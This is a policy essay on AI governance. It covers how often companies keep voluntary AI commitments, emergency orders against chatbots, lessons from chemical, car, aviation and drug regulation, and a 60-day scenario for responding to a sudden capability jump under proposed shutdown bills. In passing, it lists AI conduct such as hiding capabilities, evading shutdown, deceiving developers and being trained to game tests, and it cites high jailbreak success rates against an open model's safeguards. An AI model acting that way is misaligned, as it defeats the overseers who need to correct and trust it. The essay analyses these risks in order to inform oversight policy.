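Companies seem to keep a promise more often when it is precise and outsiders can check it. It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, and twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories did so. Wang and colleagues split the White House promise to share information into four parts, and fewer companies kept the parts that required them to reveal more about themselves. All sixteen companies belonged to a forum for sharing, nine shared information with other companies, seven belonged to a forum that disclosed information about risks, and only two had agreements to give the government non-public information.

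An earlier review in MIT Technology Review, which Wang and colleagues cite, relied on the companies' own replies and found a similar split. The companies had made progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but the review found less evidence that they shared information or rewarded outsiders who reported flaws.

Those rewards are an exception to the pattern. The promise was precise, fairly cheap and necessarily public, since a reward only works if people know about it. Yet companies scored 34 percent on average, and half scored zero. Wang and colleagues were surprised, and pointed to research showing that company policies discourage outside testers, who may fear legal action. If that is the reason, companies are put off more by losing control than by spending money.

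Vague promises can also score well. The promise to research societal risks averaged 55 percent, far above the average for the much more specific promise to protect model weights, because any constructive step earned credit. A company can hardly fail to "advance privacy" in some way, so a good score on such a promise means little.

### Stopping is faster than building

Emergency orders got the quickest results, but they mostly told a company to stop doing something, and a company that runs its own service can switch it off in minutes. The changes the Garante then asked OpenAI to make took weeks, and choosing an age-check firm took months. The blocks on Grok worked immediately in the places they covered, but the company's new safeguards were still failing journalists' tests weeks later.

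Speed also depended on what the company stood to lose. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back, while DeepSeek said it had no interest in Italy and was still banned there more than a year later.

Each emergency order named one company or product. The FCC acted almost as fast and reached nearly everyone who makes phone calls, but it was interpreting a law that already applied to them. Even a narrow order can have wide effects, as when the letter to Anthropic led to American users losing access to the models too.

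### Signatures, statutes and standards

A measure that one official can issue alone can usually be withdrawn the same way. A new president revoked Order 14110, and the commerce secretary who wrote the export-control letter later withdrew it. The Garante's president signed the ChatGPT order without the board, which suspended it 12 days later.

Measures with more signatories did not always last longer. The election accord had 27 signatories and expired after 319 days, sooner than Biden's order. The 2013 presidential order on cybersecurity had only the president's signature, but its framework stayed in use after he left office because agencies, contractors and several states had come to rely on it.

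The content of interim measures lasted mainly when someone other than the issuer had a reason to keep it. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul became a legal duty in California. The US testing center kept its agreements with developers after Executive Order 14110 was revoked. China's pass marks for chatbots became a national standard.

Executive Order 14110 lost its reporting requirement because the Commerce Department ran out of time to finalize the rule. The department took 317 of the 448 days the order was in force to propose the rule, which left 131 days to finalize it, and a presidential election fell within that period.

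Even a statute may not preserve much of the original promise. California's law requires companies to publish a framework, as they promised in Seoul, but leaves out their promise not to develop a model whose risks they could not control. Statutes can also be delayed or overridden. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI by 16 months before they had started, and Congress may yet override California's law.

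### Thirty years of evidence from chemical plants

The AI measures are at most a few years old, and nobody outside the companies regularly tracks the harm the measures are supposed to reduce. Voluntary programs in other industries have longer records and better data. One of the most studied is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry started in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent over the decade.

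The industry's trade association required every member to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified the procedures a company should have but let it choose its own targets, as the Seoul commitments did. Members graded themselves each year and did not need outside verification. The association had expelled no one, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

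King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. They used a federal inventory of toxic releases from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, for 1987 to 1996, a period that began before the program did. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each one is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant on the difference between its releases and those expected for a plant of its size and line of business.

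Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but that comparison relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The cautious reading is that the program did not speed up its members' improvement. The industry's total toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the same period, so members' progress alone could have made the program look successful.

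Later studies with longer data found more pollution but fewer accidents among members. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that members' plants released 15.9 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the program. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a cut of 69.3 percent. That estimate relies on pressure from pollution regulators, which pushed companies to join but, according to the paper, had no direct effect on accidents. Matching members with similar non-members gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents.

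Self-interest could explain the difference, since an explosion wrecks the company's own plant while pollution mostly harms its neighbors. If so, AI companies should be better at keeping promises to prevent harms that also hurt them, such as the theft of their models, than promises to prevent harms to others. The low public scores on protecting model weights do not contradict this, since companies have reason to keep their security measures secret.

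The findings on outside checks bear directly on the Accord on Super Intelligence. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) lists three features of effective programs: a threat from outside the industry, impartial checks on compliance, and a way to revise the rules. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

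These results do not rule out a modest benefit from certification, because the data are so noisy. But the codes set procedures rather than emission limits, so a certifier could presumably approve a plant whose releases had not changed. The accord's auditors may have the same problem, because they will check whether a company's controls work as the company intended.

The American nuclear industry's own safety body had more success than the chemical program, according to research by Joseph Rees that King and Lenox cite. It had fewer members, and government regulation limited competition between them. It also had the backing of the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown one of the two times the body passed on its assessments. Frontier AI has few companies too, but they compete fiercely, and no US regulator has a standing duty to act on a bad audit.

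### The carmakers' promise

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, made the kind of promise that critics of AI accords ask for, with a single numerical target, a deadline and yearly reporting by governments. It committed to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometer by 2008. Japanese and Korean carmakers accepted the same figure for 2009, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009). The three groups together sold about 90 percent of the EU's new cars, according to DieselNet's *EU*.

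ACEA's carmakers promised to cut their average emissions from 186 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 1995 to 140 grams in 2008. The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010) puts their 2008 average at 152.3 grams, so they delivered 73 percent of the promised cut. The Japanese and Korean groups came within three grams of the target in 2009, when the financial crisis was also changing what people bought.

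The carmakers' promise was precise but expensive to keep, and they fell short, which is strong evidence against the idea that companies keep precise promises. The precision did let everyone see the failure coming. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, reports that the failure was clear by 2006 and led to the binding targets. The Commission announced in February 2007 that it would propose legislation, and the EU adopted the regulation in April 2009. It required an average of 130 grams, phased in from 2012 to 2015, and charged manufacturers that exceeded their targets.

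The case supports both predictions about stopgaps. The EU waited eleven years for a law while the industry tried to regulate itself. But the law built on the monitoring scheme that had tracked the voluntary promise, so officials already had a way to measure compliance.

Official emissions fell by about 1 percent a year until 2007 and about 3 percent a year from 2008 to 2017 (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019, *From Laboratory to Road*). Carmakers met the 130-gram target two years early. The law probably caused much of the faster decline, but not all of it, because record oil prices and new car taxes were also pushing emissions down in 2008.

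However, those figures come from a laboratory test. Tietge and colleagues compared them with on-road fuel use for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. On-road emissions were about 8 percent above the official figure in 2001 and 39 percent above it in 2017. The official average fell 30 percent, from 170 to 119 grams, but the on-road average fell only about 10 percent, from about 184 grams (170 × 1.08) to 165 grams (119 × 1.39). The gap tended to jump when manufacturers redesigned a model, which suggests that they were designing for the test.

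AI developers can prepare for a known test more easily than carmakers can, because they can train a model on similar questions. Pass marks such as China's are therefore vulnerable to this kind of preparation.

The comparison with both industries has limits. Researchers could study thousands of plants and over a million cars, whereas only a dozen or so companies build frontier models. Pollution happens every day, so a few years of data show a trend. Many of the AI promises aim to prevent catastrophes that have never happened, so there is no similar record to study. The older cases are better evidence of how companies behave when a promise becomes expensive than of how much any AI accord reduces risk.

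### What a signature reveals

High compliance may not mean that a commitment had much effect, because companies tend to sign what they already do. Suppose a company was already doing 20 of the 30 things in the White House commitments and started doing five more after it signed. It would score 83 percent, but only 17 percentage points of that would come from the promise. Another company might go from 3 to 13, which would score 43 percent but add twice as many new actions. Without a baseline, the published scores don't show which company changed more.

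Selection can also bring in the dirtier companies, as it did in Responsible Care, perhaps because they had more to gain from its good name. King and Lenox describe such a program as a possible "smoke screen" that makes members look alike to outsiders. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which gives each company a reason to leave the effort to others. So comparing members with non-members could make a program look better or worse than it is, depending on who joined.

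The chemical studies could partly correct for this because they had data from before the program, many companies that never joined, and a federal inventory that did not depend on membership. The AI accords lack all three. Most of the leading American developers signed the main accords, so there are few non-signatories to compare them with. The progress reports that Wang and colleagues recommend would partly fill the gap if signatories also stated what they would have done without the accords.

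For now, the best evidence that interim measures change company behavior comes from cases where it is fairly clear what a company would otherwise have done, such as OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, Anthropic's shutdown under the export-control letter, and the five Seoul frameworks that appeared within days of the deadline. The Accord on Super Intelligence will soon provide another test. If a signatory had no outside auditor for its safety controls in September and has one in January, outsiders will be able to see the change as long as the company discloses both facts.

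## What the cases imply for a fast capability jump

A capability jump is a large rise in what AI models can do over a few weeks or months. To respond to one, a government has to notice the new capability, decide what to do, issue an instrument, get the developer to comply, and check that it did. So far governments have tended to notice late, and as far as the public record shows, no regulator discovered any of the earlier problems itself. The Garante read about the ChatGPT leak in the press, Amazon told the White House about Fable 5, and by one lawmaker's account the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. According to Lawfare, developers understand their models weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse can prepare, and this gap is widening.

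### A sixty-day example

Suppose that on day 0 an American company finishes a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. The company starts using the model internally that day, partly for research on the next model, and plans to release it to partners and the public on day 60. Assume that the company obeys the law, that nothing goes visibly wrong before release, and that each authority moves as fast as it did in the earlier cases. The table shows the day each instrument would first have an effect, depending on when officials learn of the capability.

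| Instrument | Lag in the earlier case | If officials learn on day 0 | If they learn at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | 1 day | Day 1 | Day 61 |
| Order against a public chatbot | 8–10 days | Day 60 (nothing to block earlier) | Day 68–70 |
| Ruling on an existing law | 18 days | Day 18 | Day 78 |
| Review under Order 14409 | Already in place | Day 30 | Never |
| New executive order | 56 days | Day 56 | Day 116 |
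| New voluntary accord | 60–90 days | Day 60–90 | Day 120–150 |
| New agency rules, as in China | 225 days | Day 225 | Day 285 |
| New state law, as in California | 590 days from the Seoul commitments to taking effect | Day 590 | Day 650 |

If the company tells officials on day 0, four of these instruments can take effect before release, but only the export-control letter can stop anything by itself. A ruling like the FCC's needs an existing law that covers the case, and the FCC had a two-month head start. The review under Order 14409 gives testers up to 30 days with the model but no power to delay its release. A new executive order would come four days before release, and agencies would then need time to carry it out.

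If officials learn of a capability jump only at release, they can respond only after the public has the model. The letter came one day after Amazon's warning, but that understates the delay, because Amazon needed two days after the release of Fable 5 to find the flaw. A similar sequence would put the letter on day 63.

Existing reporting duties would not help much. A company that has signed the EU code must send its model report before release, so it could wait until just before day 60. California requires large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from internal use, which could arrive as late as day 90. Incident-reporting deadlines are shorter, but they start only when an incident occurs, and a model becoming more dangerous is not in itself an incident.

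### Two months of use before release

The company in the example can use the model for 60 days before any release-based rule applies. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why internal use can be riskier than public use. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Staff can also let a model run code on company servers, change other software and start training runs, none of which a public chatbot can do.

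If a model helps to build its successor and the government switches off the public product on day 61, the company still keeps whatever its researchers learned or built with the model in the previous two months. The only measure in the cases aimed directly at this feedback loop is Anthropic's voluntary wait, which would delay research use of the model until day 14.

The laws differ in how they treat a company's internal use of AI. Kwon and Casper read the EU's AI Act more broadly than its exemption for research and testing might suggest. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and one of its recitals treats a model inside such a system as if it were on the market. They think the narrower exemption for scientific research should not cover a company that uses a model to develop its next commercial one. But these boundaries are untested. Even on this reading,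 the detailed model report is due only when the company puts the model on the market, and until then the AI Office mostly sees a high-level description of the company's procedures.

California's and New York's laws explicitly cover internal use. Companies must review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. Companies also decide which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change was big enough to report.

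The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let the government demand code and model weights from developers, but officials would first have to know which companies to ask. If a company never released its model, officials would have no reason to ask. The bill also defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply to internal use.

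Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. That targets the risk well, but regulators would have to trust the company's account of the facts. A mechanical limit, such as the total computing power a company may use to run a model before it has to report, would be easier to check, although it would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. For a jump that lasts weeks, the mechanical limit looks better because nobody would have time to argue about definitions.

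### How much time restraining one company buys

A government that restrains one company gains only the time until somebody else offers a similar model. That time ends at the latest when a similar open-weight model is released, because anyone can download the weights and no order can recall the copies.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real gap is longer.

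The gap in hacking ability seems to be wider. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, bases its six-to-seven-month estimate on a comparison of closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two earlier open models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so comparing their figures doesn't show whether the gap is still closing.

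In the example, the model is released on day 60. An open model of similar general ability would appear around day 153, and one of similar hacking ability between about day 240 and day 270. Agency rules that officials started writing only at release would arrive on day 285, and a state law on day 650. Anyone could therefore download both open models before the rules or the law took effect.

Mythos followed a similar course. Anthropic limited access to it in April 2026, and in September its own researchers reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but independent evidence points the same way. Epoch AI's *Open-weight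 models* lists a report that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders whom Anthropic gave early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software during their head start. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open models made the dispute over one company's model pointless. But a five-month head start is useful only if people use it to fix flaws, and extending the restriction on Mythos would have done nothing about GLM-5.3.

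The US government can give orders to Amazon but not to the Chinese company Zhipu. Even at home, *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues, a series of Supreme Court rulings has left a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. If Washington stopped only American releases, the best open model would still be available, because it is Chinese and about three months ahead of its American rival.

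### Triggers and powers written in advance

Two bipartisan House bills from the summer of 2026 would set the conditions for intervention before an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a model. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) gives its possible triggers:

- conduct by an AI that leads to at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
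- attempts by an AI to hide its capabilities or avoid a shutdown
- loss of control

With such a list, officials and companies would argue about the threshold while they were calm, and a company would know in advance what could lead to an order. But triggers based on deaths and damage are met only after harm has occurred. In the example, none of the listed events happens before day 60 unless the model misbehaves inside the company and somebody reports it. A trigger based on test results would take effect earlier, but companies could train their models to pass or fail the test.

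The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) is stronger on compliance. Companies would have to build the technical means to shut their models down, and would face fines of up to $20 million a day. After an order, a company would have to preserve the model's weights and confirm that it had complied, which officials would verify by audit or on-site inspection. Anyone could see that Fable 5 was offline in June 2026, but outsiders can't check whether a company has stopped using a model internally, so an order restricting internal use would be hard to enforce without inspectors.

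The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has the more detailed emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, with the same figures for casualties and damage as California's SB 53. The text in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the procedure:

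1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close.
2. The Secretary sends Congress a copy within 3 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide it within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to prove that the evidence supports the order.
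4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
5. To continue, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

Every order must state what the developer has to do to get it lifted, which Lutnick's letter did not do. An order also covers later models that the developer trains in substantial part on the restricted one, so it would apply to some of the progress a company made with the model internally.

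In the example, the order would probably start with an outside assessor. The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed assessor, who would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk. If the assessor judged on day 5 that there was such a risk, the Secretary would know by day 8. An order on day 9 would lapse by day 54, six days before the planned release, so the Secretary would need the full written finding by then. That schedule is tight, but it is much faster than most of the instruments in the table.

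Courts could not block a provisional order except on constitutional grounds, so a company might lose its main product for six weeks on a preliminary judgment. The bill would also override state laws on the transparency, auditing and incident reporting of frontier AI, including those of California and New York. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a similar plan with a more general safeguard, an emergency power for threats that outpace existing safety standards, subject to prompt court review. The whole ARI plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

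### Reports, testers and bills kept ready

Officials can't use emergency powers on a model they don't know about. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. These incidents include loss of control, theft of the weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, so the requirement would have covered much of what happened in the summer of 2026. It would not cover a new capability that has caused no trouble, and developers would normally send the bill's summaries of internal risk only once a quarter. A duty to report, within days, that a model has crossed one of the company's own thresholds would fill that gap with little extra work, since the company has to run the tests anyway. But companies might then choose thresholds that their models rarely cross.

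Government testers with permanent access would depend less on what a company chooses to report. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work at the plants and see monitoring data as it comes in. Testers inside a laboratory could learn of the capability in the example within days. Developers reasonably worry that their secrets would leak, since a model's weights are worth far more to a spy than a reactor's temperature readings. Inspectors who spend years in one company may also grow too friendly with it. Staffing is probably the harder problem, as with the EU's small AI Office, because few people with the right skills work for governments.

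Keeping a bill ready saves drafting time. In March 2020 Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days, partly because officials had already prepared a draft for a flu pandemic. The Act had a two-year limit, and the Commons voted every six months on whether its temporary powers should continue. The AI Kill Switch Act was also ready early. Its text is dated 13 July 2026, and its sponsors unveiled it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

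*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September, with new rules on containing models under test. But the House floor was closed to AI bills that summer, as Saxena found. In Washington the slow part is reaching agreement, and a good draft cannot produce that. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. Shutdown powers resemble the strict bills that failed, although a disaster could quickly change their prospects.

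### Emergency powers over aircraft and drugs

Other regulators already work with emergency powers like the ones in the FRONTIER Act. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 planes the next day with an emergency airworthiness directive. On 24 January, 18 days later, it approved an inspection procedure, and planes that passed could fly again. The controls on Anthropic's models also lasted 18 days, but during the grounding every airline knew what it had to do.

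The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can temporarily put a new drug under the strictest controls to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. It must give 30 days' notice, and the order lasts two years and can be extended by one. In February 2018 the DEA used this power on a whole class of drugs related to fentanyl, so that chemists could not escape the ban by changing a molecule slightly. Congress extended the temporary ban several times before making it permanent in July 2025.

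| Power | When it binds | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA emergency directive | When the aircraft's owner receives it | None | A federal appeals court |
| DEA temporary control | After 30 days' notice | Two years, plus one | No direct review; defendants can challenge it at trial |
| Provisional order under the FRONTIER Act (proposed) | When the developer receives it | 45 days | A hearing at the Commerce Department; courts only on constitutional claims |
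| Final order under the FRONTIER Act (proposed) | When the developer receives it | 90 days, renewable | A federal court in Washington |
| June 2026 export-control letter | When the company received it | None | Largely exempt from the usual court challenges |

The proposed AI orders would be shorter than orders under either existing power. The FAA can do without a time limit because an airline can end the grounding of its planes by passing an inspection. AI developers have no agreed inspection to pass, so a fixed end date matters more.

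A regulator can have emergency powers and still use them badly. After a 737 MAX 8 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to handle the fault but left the planes flying. A second 737 MAX 8 crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA had relied heavily on Boeing's own account of the flight control system involved. An AI regulator without its own testers would rely on developers in the same way.

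### Whether standing powers are safer than improvised ones

Opponents of standing powers expect officials to use them for the wrong reasons and to hide the evidence. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen, 2026) cautions that the word "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. The same could happen to "imminent catastrophic risk". The FRONTIER Act would leave the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department sent the June letter. The Secretary would have to publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. A politically motivated provisional order could therefore run for 45 days and lapse while only Congress and the company had seen its reasons.

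Time limits also fail if officials can renew a measure without anyone else's approval. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than four decades later. The FRONTIER Act sets no limit on renewals of its 90-day orders, although each renewal needs a new finding that a court can review.

Supporters answer that governments will intervene anyway. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticized Order 14409 for relying on broad discretion and seeking to bypass ordinary rule-making. Four days later, the Commerce Department used a secret letter to take two models offline. Hendrix took the episode as further evidence that companies and the public need a more stable system. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) called for an option between inaction and shutdown.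 The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could sue over any other attempt.

That clause is the best argument for the bill, but it has a gap. It covers only actions based substantially on catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's letter was based on possible use by foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could give the same reason and avoid the hearing, the deadlines and the report to Congress. Congress could close the gap by applying the procedure to any order that takes a released model offline, whatever the stated reason.

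The improvised power had no published criteria, hearing or end date, and on the evidence so far it did worse than a standing power would have. This is one case, and no government has yet tried a standing power over frontier models, so the comparison is between a real event and an untested procedure. Still, that procedure would have required officials to write down which problem Anthropic had to fix.

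Foreign customers may dislike both a secret letter and a published procedure. POLITICO relayed a report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" over US technology. A published procedure might reassure foreign buyers more than a letter does, or it might confirm that the switch exists. The AI Policy Network, which backs the Lieu bill, takes the optimistic view. In a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, its president, Mark Beall, said "Brakes are the reason cars go fast".

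People who expect gradual progress see less need for such measures. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades, because organizations adopt new tools slowly. On that view, governments have time to pass ordinary laws and should focus on making society more resilient, for example by fixing software faster. The Mythos episode gives this view some support, since defenders used the model to find thousands of flaws before a comparable open model appeared.

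But slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not slow down an attacker, who needs no approval, or a company that uses its own model the day it is ready. The disagreement is therefore about whether a few users could cause great harm with a model before ordinary institutions react. Faster reporting and better testers would help under either forecast, so a gradualist could support them and still reject a shutdown power. Such a power would have drawbacks even if it were never used, because an official who can stop a product can also get concessions from its maker by hinting at an order.
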